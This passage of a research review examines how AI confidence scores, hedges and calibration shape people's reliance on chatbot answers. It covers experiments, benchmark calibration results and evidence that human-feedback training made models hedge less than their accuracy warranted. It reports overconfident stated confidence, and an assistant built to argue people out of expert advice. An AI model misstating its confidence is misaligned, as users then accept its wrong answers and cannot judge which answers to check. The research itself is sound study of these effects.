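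To help with that choice, a system's confidence must also be higher on right answers than on wrong ones, a property called signal sensitivity. The table compares three invented systems that give the same 100 answers but display different confidence.

| | Constant | Informative | Informative but overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on 60 answers, 54 of them right | 70% | 90% | 99% |
| Confidence on the other 40, 16 of them right | 70% | 40% | 80% |
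| Average calibration error | 0 | 0 | 21 points |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Errors caught by 40 checks (of 30) | 12 | 24 | 24 |

The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. AUC measures signal sensitivity as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the confidence is uninformative, and 1 means it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Because the Brier score reflects both calibration and sensitivity, the overconfident system scores slightly worse than the constant one, even though the overconfident system is far more helpful to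 someone deciding which answers to check.

A developer could fix the overconfident system by displaying 90% instead of 99%, and 40% instead of 80%. Relabelling would not help the constant system. *Beyond Accuracy*, by ZhaoBin Li and Mark Steyvers, makes the general point that developers can often correct calibration after training, but usually have to change the model or its training to improve sensitivity. Users could also correct the overconfident system's figures in their heads, if they knew how far off they were.

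### When a less accurate AI helps more

The mathematical model in *Beyond Accuracy* shows how much signal sensitivity can be worth. In its simplest version, a person has the same probability h of answering any question correctly, and the AI is right with probability a. The AI's confidence scores, converted to log-odds, form one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong ones, with centres d standard deviations apart. The person follows the AI whenever its confidence implies that it is more likely to be right than they are. Their final accuracy is then:

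accuracy = a[1 − Φ(r)] + h[aΦ(r) + (1 − a)Φ(r + d)]

r = [logit(h) − logit(a)] / d − d/2

Here Φ(x) is the share of the normal curve below x, and logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The first part of the formula counts the right answers the person takes from the AI. The second part counts the questions they answer alone and multiplies that count by their own accuracy.

A person and an AI who are each right 55% of the time can together get 77 out of 100 questions right if the AI's confidence separates its right and wrong answers almost perfectly (d = 3.3, or an AUC of 0.99). The person follows the AI on about 55 questions and gets 52 right, then answers the other 45 alone and gets 25 right. With a 66% accurate AI whose confidence is uninformative, the person can do no better than follow it every time and get 66. But a person who is only guessing should always follow the AI, so only its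 accuracy matters.

Li and Steyvers tested the model with 110 people, who watched moving dots for three seconds and named the most common of four colours. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence, had a chance to revise their own answer, and learned the correct colour. Each person did this 100 times with one of five simulated AIs. The last row of the table applies the formula to a person who is right 55% of the time without the AI, which was the average in the experiment.

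| AI's accuracy | 66% | 66% | 66% | 66% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of its confidence | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| People's accuracy before advice | 57% | 55% | 53% | 53% | 57% |
| People's accuracy after advice | 67% | 69% | 73% | 78% | 78% |
| Accuracy predicted by the formula | 66% | 71% | 76% | 82% | 77% |

The 55% accurate AI led to significantly better decisions than any of the three 66% accurate AIs with less informative confidence. Among the four equally accurate AIs, people did better as sensitivity rose, which means they were choosing better when to follow the advice. They could learn this more easily because they saw the right answer after every round. But the largest gains required almost perfect confidence scores. An AUC of 0.76 raised final accuracy by only two points compared with uninformative scores.

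### Confidence that is too high or too low

Poor calibration can also do harm, because people tend to accept confidence figures as accurate. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, ran two experiments with 126 people each. Participants decided whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw an AI's choice with a confidence figure, and could then change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

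After ten practice photographs, participants rated their trust in the AI and judged whether it was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They then worked through 30 more photographs without feedback. In the first experiment, they had no feedback during practice either. In the second, the researchers told them beforehand which of the three it was, showed them during practice whether each answer was right, and gave them the AI's overall accuracy when practice ended.

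| | 60% confidence | 70% confidence | 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No explanation or feedback** | | | |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 29.6% | 28.2% | 41.3% |
| Did not switch to the AI's right answer | 83.3% | 73.0% | 73.2% |
| Gain in accuracy from advice (points) | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| Recognised the miscalibration | 28.6% | – | 26.2% |
| **Explanation and feedback** | | | |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 32.1% | 29.1% | 31.6% |
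| Did not switch to the AI's right answer | 80.3% | 72.7% | 80.4% |
| Gain in accuracy from advice (points) | 7.0 | 12.5 | 8.0 |
| Recognised the miscalibration | 76.2% | – | 73.8% |

The rates for not switching to correct answers look high because they appear to include cases where participants had agreed with the AI from the start. Participants answered correctly about 65% of the time on their own, so only around a third of the AI's correct suggestions could have changed their answers.

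Without an explanation, overconfidence led people to adopt more wrong answers but no more right ones, while underconfidence led them to adopt fewer right answers but no fewer wrong ones. If people had become more or less willing to accept advice in general, we would expect both rates to change. One possible reason they didn't is that participants with the overconfident AI were already accepting most of the right suggestions that contradicted them. Another is that the confidence figures for individual photographs may have separated right from wrong answers differently in each group. Li and colleagues report that these figures varied within 15 points of the average, but not how much higher they were on right answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that displaying the wrong average confidence does harm, but it doesn't separate the effect of calibration from that of signal sensitivity.

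Only 26% to 29% of people recognised that the AI's confidence was miscalibrated, which is no better than guessing among three options. They had little chance of doing better, because they could compare the AI's answers only with their own uncertain ones. Even with feedback, miscalibration would be hard to notice, since an AI that states 80% confidence and gets seven out of ten answers right is only one short of the expected eight. People also trusted the AI about equally whether its confidence was too low, accurate or too high.

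With an explanation and feedback, about three quarters recognised the problem, but their decisions were no more accurate. People with the overconfident AI adopted fewer wrong answers and also fewer right ones. People with the underconfident AI did not accept significantly more of its advice, although knowing that it was more accurate than its displayed confidence gave them good reason to. Trust in the overconfident AI's predictions was 4.4 out of 7, compared with 5.2 in the first experiment, although its accuracy was the same. Trust in the underconfident AI's predictions was also lower.

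Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a coworker, taking overconfidence for arrogance and underconfidence for lack of skill. The wording of the explanation may have contributed, because it illustrated overconfidence with an AI that claimed 90% and was right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. The explanation also came with feedback, so the experiment can't show which made people more suspicious.

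Better calibration doesn't necessarily change what people do, either. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) asked 150 people how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity given a forecast of rain, and 175 people how likely they were to approve a loan given the predicted chance of repayment. Each person saw 20 cases and learned the outcome of each. Calibrating the predictions reduced their average error from about 9 percentage points to less than 1 for rain, and from about 6 to less than 1 for loans. People's trust did not change significantly, and their decisions followed the predictions about as closely as before. The original errors were fairly small, so participants had little chance of noticing the improvement in 20 cases.

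A deliberate distortion did change their decisions. According to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. A standard formula for the perceived probability is:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, the value Nizri and colleagues used, people weigh a displayed 90% as if it were about 79%. They therefore made the calibrated figures more extreme, so a calibrated 79% would be displayed as 90% or slightly more. In both tasks, people's decisions then followed the predictions significantly more closely than with calibration alone, but their reported trust still did not differ.

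This correlation measures how consistently people followed the predictions, not whether they made better decisions. Nizri and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been. That need not conflict with the city experiment, because exaggerated confidence can help people who would otherwise give too little weight to good advice, but it will hurt those who already give it enough.

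### Can people learn how to read the confidence?

People are more likely to see through misleading confidence if they find out which answers were right. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied this with questions about little-known capital cities. They first showed 25 people only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on nearly 90% of replies with confident openings, such as "I'm certain it's", and about 10% of those with doubtful ones.

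Participants also relied on nearly 90% of replies with plain openings such as "The answer is". People evidently read an unhedged answer as confident, so a chatbot that rarely hedges will seem confident almost all the time. The language models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023 rarely hedged unless prompted, which the researchers attribute partly to training on human ratings.

Three new groups of 25 people then played 50 rounds, seeing the result after every decision. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing if they chose to look the answer up instead. Half of the answers were wrong. In one group, every right answer was worded confidently and every wrong one was hedged, and people made good decisions 97% of the time. In the other two groups, the wording of five answers in the first 20 rounds didn't match whether they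 were right, but there were no mismatches after that.

| | Good decisions, first 20 rounds | Good decisions, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers with confident wording | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers with hedges | 66% | 98% |

In both of these groups, the best strategy was to follow every confident answer and look up every hedged one, which would have given about 75% good decisions in the first 20 rounds and 100% in the last 30. So people who saw confident errors did about as well as they could while the errors were happening, but fell short afterwards. They also followed hedged answers a little more often than people in the first experiment (9% against 3%), although every hedged answer they saw was wrong. Hedged right answers worsened people's decisions more at first, but the effect disappeared.

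The groups were small, and Zhou and colleagues removed the worst-performing 20% of participants to exclude careless ones, which probably raised the scores. "Lasting" harm here means harm over 30 rounds of a quiz. A user who has just seen a chatbot make five confident mistakes cannot know that it has since improved, so some continued suspicion is understandable.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, found that people recovered much better from overconfidence. Across 50 rounds, 200 participants judged whether an AI had correctly picked the most common colour of dot. There was no most common colour, so participants could learn only from the AI's confidence and the feedback after each round. The AI's confidence was standard, too high, too low, or reversed so that it was higher on wrong answers.

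| Correct judgments | Standard | Too high | Too low | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten rounds | 62% | 55% | 62% | 42% |
| Last ten rounds | 86% | 87% | 88% | 69% |

With standard confidence, people went from accepting 72% of the AI's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones to accepting 90% and 18%. Their d′, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, rose from about 0.6 to 2.2. By the end, people with an overconfident AI did just as well. Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. Over the last 20 rounds, 44% of people in that group were still right at most 60% of the time, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

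The difference between calibration and signal sensitivity helps explain why overconfidence did more lasting harm in the capital-city quiz than in the dot experiment. In the dot experiment, the overconfident AI typically displayed about 88% confidence when it was right and 50% when it was wrong, so people could correct for its overconfidence by accepting only answers with confidence above about 75%. In the quiz, the confident errors were worded like the confident right answers, so people could not use such a rule to separate them.

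The learning conditions in the dot experiment were also unusually good. The confidence scores were so informative that an ideal participant could have been right 97% of the time, and people got feedback on 50 answers in about nine minutes. Chatbot users often get no such feedback, and if they discover a mistake months later, they may already be using a different model.

### What people infer from an ordinary answer

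Most chatbot answers come without a confidence figure, so users have to judge them by the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared such judgments with the models' internal confidence, calculated from token probabilities. The 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each was right.

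With the models' normal explanations, people's estimates had an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, barely better than chance. The models' internal confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The formula from *Beyond Accuracy*, which assumes bell-shaped scores, converts these to separations of about 0.3 standard deviations for people and 1.0 for the models. Most of the useful information in the models' internal confidence about which answers were likely to be wrong didn't reach the reader.

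People also overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers, perhaps partly because of the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions from across the models' confidence levels, so the two models that answered them were right only about half the time. Participants may have expected accuracy closer to the models' normal performance.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People's estimates were lowest when the explanation said "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure", and highest with "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised estimates but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54, compared with 0.57 for a bare statement of the answer and the model's confidence). A detailed explanation can therefore cancel some of the effect of a hedge without giving the reader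 any better reason to believe the answer.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated, without running a new experiment, what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the cases where it already matched. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones than with normal explanations.

But when people had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, matched wording did not make them more accurate. They chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions. They were better at telling which answers to doubt but didn't have better answers of their own, much like the workers in the census experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy.

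### How accurate is the confidence of current models?

In 2025, models were badly overconfident on very hard questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* tests models on 2,500 expert-level questions and records their stated confidence. On its leaderboard that August, models answered between 3% and 25% of the questions correctly, with calibration errors of 34 to 89 percentage points. The test exaggerates the problem, because the organisers generally considered only questions that several leading models had got wrong.

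*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable picture of the best models. The researchers wrote 200 four-option questions and kept them private so that models could not have seen them in training. The questions cover spatial puzzles, exact calculations, single words from well-known books, and facts a model couldn't know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers asked 15 models for an answer and a confidence figure for each question. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875.

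| | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human tester | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Random guessing at 25% confidence | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their confidence honestly. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation, but newer models did not always beat older ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test, had the worst score. Nearly all of its confidence figures were close to 25% or above 80%, and it was severely overconfident on the spatial puzzles and the words from books. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of confidence figures, and its higher-confidence answers were more often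 right. It was somewhat underconfident on all four kinds of question.

The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so a low score doesn't by itself show that the displayed confidence would help a user choose which answers to check. It is more informative to compare the score with what constant confidence would have earned. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored about 0.143 by stating 82.7% on every answer. It actually scored 0.103, so its confidence figures did distinguish stronger answers from weaker ones. The human tester was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 with constant confidence, but the tester's actual score matched those of the best models. This suggests that the tester was better at recognising likely mistakes, although this was one volunteer with internet access and a minute per question.

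The benchmark is small, covers unusual questions, and predates the newest models. It also measures the confidence models state when prompted for a number, which most chatbot users never see. Part of the spread in confidence probably comes from the mix of questions, since it is easier to recognise that the colour of a kiosk is unknowable than to spot an error in a calculation.

The small model studied in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) was overconfident in its forecasts. When it stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right only 44% of the time. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right. The probe's average calibration error was about 4 percentage points, compared with 9 for the model's stated confidence. But the probe was about as good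 as the stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.756 against 0.758. Displaying the probe's estimates would therefore give users a more accurate idea of how often the model is wrong, but wouldn't help them tell which answers are wrong any better than the stated confidence does.

Signal sensitivity can also vary with the subject. On the set of questions labelled Al Jazeera, the AUC of the forecasting model's stated confidence fell to 0.587, where 0.5 is chance. A user who had learned from other questions to rely on the model's high confidence figures would have had little warning that they were much less informative here.

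## Does showing doubt make people trust the system more?

Showing doubt may change what people think of a system even when it doesn't help them find wrong answers. They might trust the system as a whole more because it shows doubt. They might believe its unmarked answers more because others are marked as doubtful. Or they might check answers less because the checking seems to have been done already.

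These three claims need different evidence. A questionnaire can show whether people trust the system more. To test whether people believe unmarked answers more, researchers have to compare how readily they accept those answers when other answers are marked as uncertain and when none are. Less checking would show up in searches, clicks and reading time, and could happen without any change in reported trust.

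### Experts who admit doubt

Much of the case that showing doubt increases trust comes from research on human advisers. In 2010 Karmarkar and Tormala reported three experiments in which consumers read persuasive messages, such as a restaurant recommendation, from people with more or less expertise. Experts were more persuasive when they expressed some uncertainty, while non-experts were more persuasive when they expressed certainty. They proposed that people expect experts to be sure and amateurs to be unsure, and become more involved in a message that surprises them.

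Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024) repeated the restaurant experiment with 1,018 people in *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion*, but did not reproduce its result. Their study was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before they collected data. Experts persuaded more when they sounded certain, by 0.28 standard deviations (margin of error 0.03 to 0.52). At that size, a random reader of the certain version would be more persuaded than a random reader of the uncertain version about 58% of the time. For non-experts, the difference was 0.10 in the same direction and was not statistically significant. The reason the writer gave for being certain or uncertain did not change the pattern.

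Other studies of human advisers disagree too. Evans, Stavrova and Rosenbusch (2020), in *Expressions of doubt and trust in online user reviews*, note that some find more trust in confident advisers and others in doubtful ones. One reason may be that listeners differ. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, tested how far people think past the first answer that comes to mind. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and preferred moderately confident forecasters.

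That preference for moderate confidence disappeared when the context suggested that the forecaster could be nearly certain. This matters for chatbots because many of the questions people ask them have settled answers. A forecaster who gives a team a 70% chance of winning may look thoughtful, but a chatbot that is only 70% sure what year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened may look badly informed.

### An unsure adviser or uncertain advice

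In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), a set of 11 studies with 4,806 people, Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons distinguished advisers' doubt about themselves ("I'm not sure") from uncertainty about the event ("there is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win"). In most of the studies, participants predicted that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more if they were right. The advice for each game came from a different person and was always good, because the researchers based it on betting markets. Participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020).

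| Wording of the advice | Rating compared with a plain prediction |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure but" the Cubs will win | Lower |
| The Cubs "will probably win" | Lower |
| "I am X% confident that" the Cubs will win | About the same |
| "There is a 57% chance that" the Cubs will win | Higher |
| A range for the total number of points | No lower |

The preference for probabilities was stronger when people had to choose between two advisers, one who made a flat prediction and one who gave an approximate probability. People chose the adviser who gave a probability 82.4% of the time when that was the second adviser, and 83.8% of the time when it was the first.

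*Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022) is a blog post about these studies by someone who makes population forecasts for local councils and finds that planners usually want a single number. The post questions whether people really prefer a 95% prediction to a 100% one, and suggests that complete certainty may simply lack credibility. That is plausible for sport, where everyone knows the result is uncertain. If so, the preference would be partly a rejection of false certainty rather than a reward for humility.

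Numerical uncertainty about facts, as opposed to forecasts, doesn't seem to damage trust. In a later paper, Gaertig and Simmons cite research by van der Bles and colleagues (2020) that found no evidence that people trusted a scientific source less when it gave a numerical range, either alone or around its best estimate. This doesn't show that expressing doubt raises trust.

### Doubt attached to bad advice

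The sports advice in 2018 was always good, so those studies couldn't show whether expressing doubt in numbers also makes bad advice more persuasive. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested this in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice ...*, which reports 12 experiments with 17,615 people. Participants first made their own estimate, such as the total points in a football game. They then saw an adviser's best guess, either alone or with a range that had, for example, a 75% chance of containing the result. In most experiments, they finally chose which estimate to submit for a bonus. The researchers attributed the advice to a statistical model in ten experiments and to a person in the other two.

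In 11 of the 12 experiments, people followed the advice more when it came with a range, and the difference was significant in seven. The typical increase was small, about three percentage points, but it is evidence that displaying uncertainty can make people more willing to follow a machine's advice.

The increase did not appear to depend on whether the advice was good. In one baseball experiment, half of the participants saw sensible forecasts and half saw forecasts that the researchers had randomly moved five to eight hits away from those. People followed the sensible forecasts about eight points more often, so they could partly tell the difference. Adding a range raised their use of both kinds of forecast by about two points. That increase was not significant on its own, and there was no sign that it differed between the two kinds.

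In another baseball experiment, every forecast was a random number between 13 and 26, and participants' own estimates were more accurate on average. Adding a range to the forecast still increased overreliance, raising the share who chose the random number from 31.1% to 35.4%. Seeing how badly the adviser had done on earlier games made people follow it less, but did not detectably weaken the effect of the range.

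The increase seems to come partly from trust. In an experiment about other people's preferences, participants rated the same guesses from an adviser 5.4 out of 9 for accuracy when they saw no range, and 5.7 or 5.8 when they saw one. The wider 95% range had almost the same effect as the 75% range. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people may care more about seeing that an adviser has considered uncertainty than about how much uncertainty there is.

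But a range also gives people a way to check their own estimate. Someone who predicts 70 points and reads that the total will probably be between 30 and 60 has a reason to reconsider, whatever they think of the model. If the range only improved people's opinion of the adviser, its effect should have been similar whether their own estimates fell inside or outside it. The table shows how often people chose the adviser's guess in three of the experiments.

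| | Own estimate inside: no range shown | Own estimate inside: range shown | Own estimate outside: no range shown | Own estimate outside: range shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, good forecasts | 23.6% | 26.5% | 56.2% | 60.5% |
| Baseball, random forecasts | 26.2% | 28.0% | 45.8% | 58.8% |
| Preferences, 95% range | 31.7% | 28.2% | 36.3% | 46.3% |

The range mainly moved people whose estimates lay outside it. In an experiment on COVID-19 deaths, people whose estimates lay inside the range gave the model's advice significantly less weight when they saw the range, perhaps because they took it as support for their own number. These comparisons were exploratory, but they suggest that much of the extra reliance came from using the range as information. That makes sense when the model is good, but with the random baseball forecasts it pushed people towards a worse number. People couldn't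 tell from the range that these forecasts were bad, because it was just as wide as the range around good forecasts in the other baseball experiments and was also presented as a 90% range.

### Chatbots that admit doubt

Hedging by language models has produced little sign of the same rise in trust. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, hedges did not change beliefs about the chatbot's competence or honesty. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure", which describe the adviser, made people less willing to use the chatbot, but hedges such as "it's unclear", which describe the question, did not. This matches the results for human advisers fairly well, since they also became less appealing when they said "I'm not sure".

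Xu and colleagues' Codenames experiment is the main exception. Players trusted the system most when it showed moderate doubt, but they also performed best then, so some of the extra trust may have been deserved.

Trust ratings are a poor guide to whether people follow a system's mistakes. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about 15 points, while trust beliefs stayed the same. In the experiment on clarifying questions by Zheng and colleagues, acceptance of faulty answers rose by 13 points without a significant change in trust.

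An experiment on other features of an assistant's manner also found that they can affect people's impressions and decisions differently. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people whether a fictional city should set aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier, as a group of experts recommended. Participants decided before and after chatting with an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which always used the same prepared arguments against the experts. For some participants the assistant was warm, with greetings, praise and emojis, and for some it explained the arguments through their job, studies or hobbies.

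The plain assistant shifted people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth and personal explanations each reduced that shift when used alone, but not when combined. With every version, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat, and the researchers detected no difference between versions in how often decisions changed. People who trusted the assistant more were more likely to follow it, but neither feature changed decisions by changing trust. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI thought the assistant was less competent but followed it more.

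This experiment did not vary humility, so it can't show what an admission of doubt would do. It shows that a trait can correlate with trust, and trust with reliance, even when changing the assistant's manner doesn't affect people's decisions. The experiment also had no right answer by design, so following the assistant was neither overreliance nor good judgment. A direct test of AI humility would have an assistant admit a mistake or limitation while answering questions with known answers, then measure people's trust and how often they accept its later errors.

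### Why results with people may not carry over

When people express doubt, listeners can ask why. Ulmer and colleagues explain that a speaker who says "I am sure" takes on more responsibility and faces more criticism if the claim is wrong. Listeners also judge whether the speaker is reliable and whether the speaker has reasons to mislead them. Users of a language model can assess its response but not an intention behind it, and they often can't judge the content because they are asking about something they don't know.

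A person's doubt is also more likely to be informative than a chatbot's. Ulmer and colleagues compared five commercial models' use of confident and doubtful phrases with the accuracy of their answers. The results ranged from phrasing that matched accuracy perfectly to confident wording that was more common on wrong answers. Someone who has learned that a coworker's "I think" usually means a real gap in knowledge can't safely assume the same of a new chatbot.

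Hedging's effect on trust may also change over time. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which confident speakers seemed persuasive at first but lost credibility when they proved wrong, while speakers who had hedged lost less trust. In Warren and colleagues' survey experiment, trust in a chatbot likewise fell further after a wrong answer when that answer had a high-confidence label. So hedging may preserve trust among users who discover mistakes, even if it wins none at the start. Many chatbot users never discover the mistakes, and the confident system then keeps its advantage.

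Gaertig and Simmons found the effect of ranges mostly with statistical models, so people may accept uncertainty from non-human advisers too. The kind of question may matter more than the kind of adviser. All their experiments concerned things that participants could not know for certain, and Gaertig and Simmons warn that people may want clearer recommendations in medicine. Their ranges were also numerical, so the results provide little evidence about how people respond to a conversational "I'm not sure".

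### Belief in the unmarked answers

The claim about unmarked answers comes from research on fake news. In 2020 Pennycook and colleagues described an implied truth effect, in which putting warnings on some headlines made people more likely to believe headlines without them. Readers may assume that fact-checkers have cleared the unmarked headlines, even if no one has checked them.

A chatbot could have the same effect by hedging some of its answers. But more belief in the rest isn't always a mistake. If a share *a* of all answers is right, and the system marks a share *m*ᵣ of the right answers and *m*𝓌 of the wrong ones, then:

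probability that an unmarked answer is right = a(1 − mᵣ) / [a(1 − mᵣ) + (1 − a)(1 − m𝓌)]

Suppose a system gets 70 of 100 answers right and marks 20 as doubtful, 16 of which are wrong. Of the 80 unmarked answers, 66 are right, so a user should raise their confidence in an unmarked answer from 70% to 82.5%. If the marks were random, unmarked answers would still be right only 70% of the time on average, and any extra confidence in them would be unjustified.

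The inference is safer for AI than for headlines in one respect. An unmarked headline may be one that nobody has checked, while a system that calculates its confidence for every answer has at least assessed the unmarked ones. But when a system rarely hedges, the lack of a hedge is very little reason to believe an answer more. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from excerpts. It was wrong 67% of the time and hedged in only 7.5% of its responses. Even if every hedge had been on a wrong answer, about 64% of the unhedged answers would still have been wrong.

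Palmeira and Heath's experiments indirectly support the idea that selective doubt makes an adviser more credible. Forecasters whose confidence varied from one prediction to the next seemed more expert, sometimes even when their average confidence was lower. Listeners probably take this variation as a sign that the forecaster knows which predictions are strong. However, a system that adds hedges at random would also vary in the confidence it expresses.

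AI experiments offer little evidence of an implied truth effect. Nahar and colleagues found no sign that abstaining on some questions made the remaining answers, true or invented, seem more accurate. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, acceptance of unhedged answers, averaged over right and wrong ones, was about 78% in the group that never saw a hedge, 74% in the group that saw first-person hedges on other answers and 81% in the group that saw impersonal ones. The small rise with impersonal hedges came entirely from right answers. With first-person hedges, acceptance of unhedged wrong answers was eleven points lower than in the group without hedges, the opposite of an implied truth effect.

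By contrast, two other results weakly suggest that showing doubt may increase trust. When the hedges in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* followed the model's own uncertainty, people accepted unhedged errors slightly more often, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Villavicencio and colleagues found that highlighting uncertain words in red made people more likely to accept answers overall, perhaps because they assumed the unhighlighted text was correct. However, the experiment didn't measure belief in highlighted and unhighlighted passages separately.

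The hedges in the medical experiment and the abstentions Nahar and colleagues used were also unrelated to whether an answer was likely to be wrong. People may have sensed this and drawn no conclusion from a missing mark. An implied truth effect seems more likely with a system that usually marks the right places, because its users would learn to be less careful when they see no mark. Such a system could improve decisions overall but make its rare unmarked errors harder to catch.

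### Less checking

The behavioural evidence is better for the claim that a display can replace people's own checking. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the diagram of reasoning steps opened fewer links and searched the web less than people who saw no display. An interviewee told Warren and colleagues that high confidence meant the chatbot had already verified the answer. That belief might stop someone from checking, but one interviewee's account doesn't show how common it is.

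People who saw the diagram checked less, but it is less clear that this did harm. They did not accept more wrong answers than people without a display. Skipping the checks that mattered should have made them accept more, unless something else in the diagram helped them spot errors. Nearly all of the drop in searching may have been on questions where the AI was right and a search had little to find.

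Not all displays of uncertainty reduce checking. People checked hedged answers more often than unhedged ones in Kim and colleagues' experiment and in a small pilot by Sohn and colleagues. In the medical experiment, people who saw first-person hedges also did not search less on unhedged answers than people who never saw a hedge.

The difference may come from what each display adds. People who see a hedge learn that something is missing but get nothing more to read. The diagram showed claims, arguments and scores, which could look like the result of an investigation. Clarifying questions had a similar effect, since people who had answered them read the system's answer more quickly. People seem more likely to skip checking when they see extra material that looks careful than when they see a plain admission of doubt.

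### When more trust is deserved

But more trust is not a problem if the system deserves it. In all of Gaertig and Simmons's experiments with good forecasts, the model or adviser was more accurate than the participants. Yet in their largest football experiment, people chose the model's forecast only 30% of the time when it came without a range and 33% when it came with one. They were relying on the model too little, so the increase with a range was an improvement.

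The same could be true of a good chatbot. Suppose an uncertainty display raises acceptance of both right and wrong answers by three percentage points. If the system is right 90% of the time, users will accept 27 more right answers and three more wrong ones out of every 1,000 answers it gives. If it is right half the time, they will accept 15 more of each.

But this gain doesn't require the display to carry any information about individual answers. A friendlier voice that raised acceptance by three points would produce the same gain, and so would an accurate statement that the system is right nine times in ten. Users would be no better at finding the three extra errors. With a system that is right 90% of the time, the extra acceptance does more harm than good when following a wrong answer is more than nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true of a drug dose,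 where rejecting a right answer may only mean asking a pharmacist.

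## Do training and product pressures favour honest doubt?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers decided which answers to hedge, but in a commercial chatbot, training largely decides this. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then teach it to follow instructions. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which they would prefer. The chatbot learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to mark down hedged responses, the chatbot will learn to hedge less, even though nobody wanted it to sound surer than it should.

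### Ratings and reward models

Zhou and colleagues found signs that training on human feedback made models from 2023 and earlier express less doubt. When prompted to express their certainty, base versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 used more doubtful phrases than confident ones, while versions trained on human feedback used more confident phrases. A version of GPT-3 with only instruction training still resembled the base model, which suggests that the human-feedback stage caused the change.

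The researchers also used a public reward model to score replies to questions about capital cities, varying how the replies opened. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, replies with confident openings such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and replies with doubtful openings scored −1.86.

The human comparisons behind that reward model showed a much smaller bias. Doubtful phrases appeared in 5.02% of the responses that people rejected and 4.47% of those they preferred. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in rejected responses (2.95% against 2.72%), so people weren't rewarding displays of certainty. They preferred plain answers, which participants in the capital-city quiz read as confident. The analysis didn't account for whether the responses were correct, so people may have rejected some hedged responses because they were worse.

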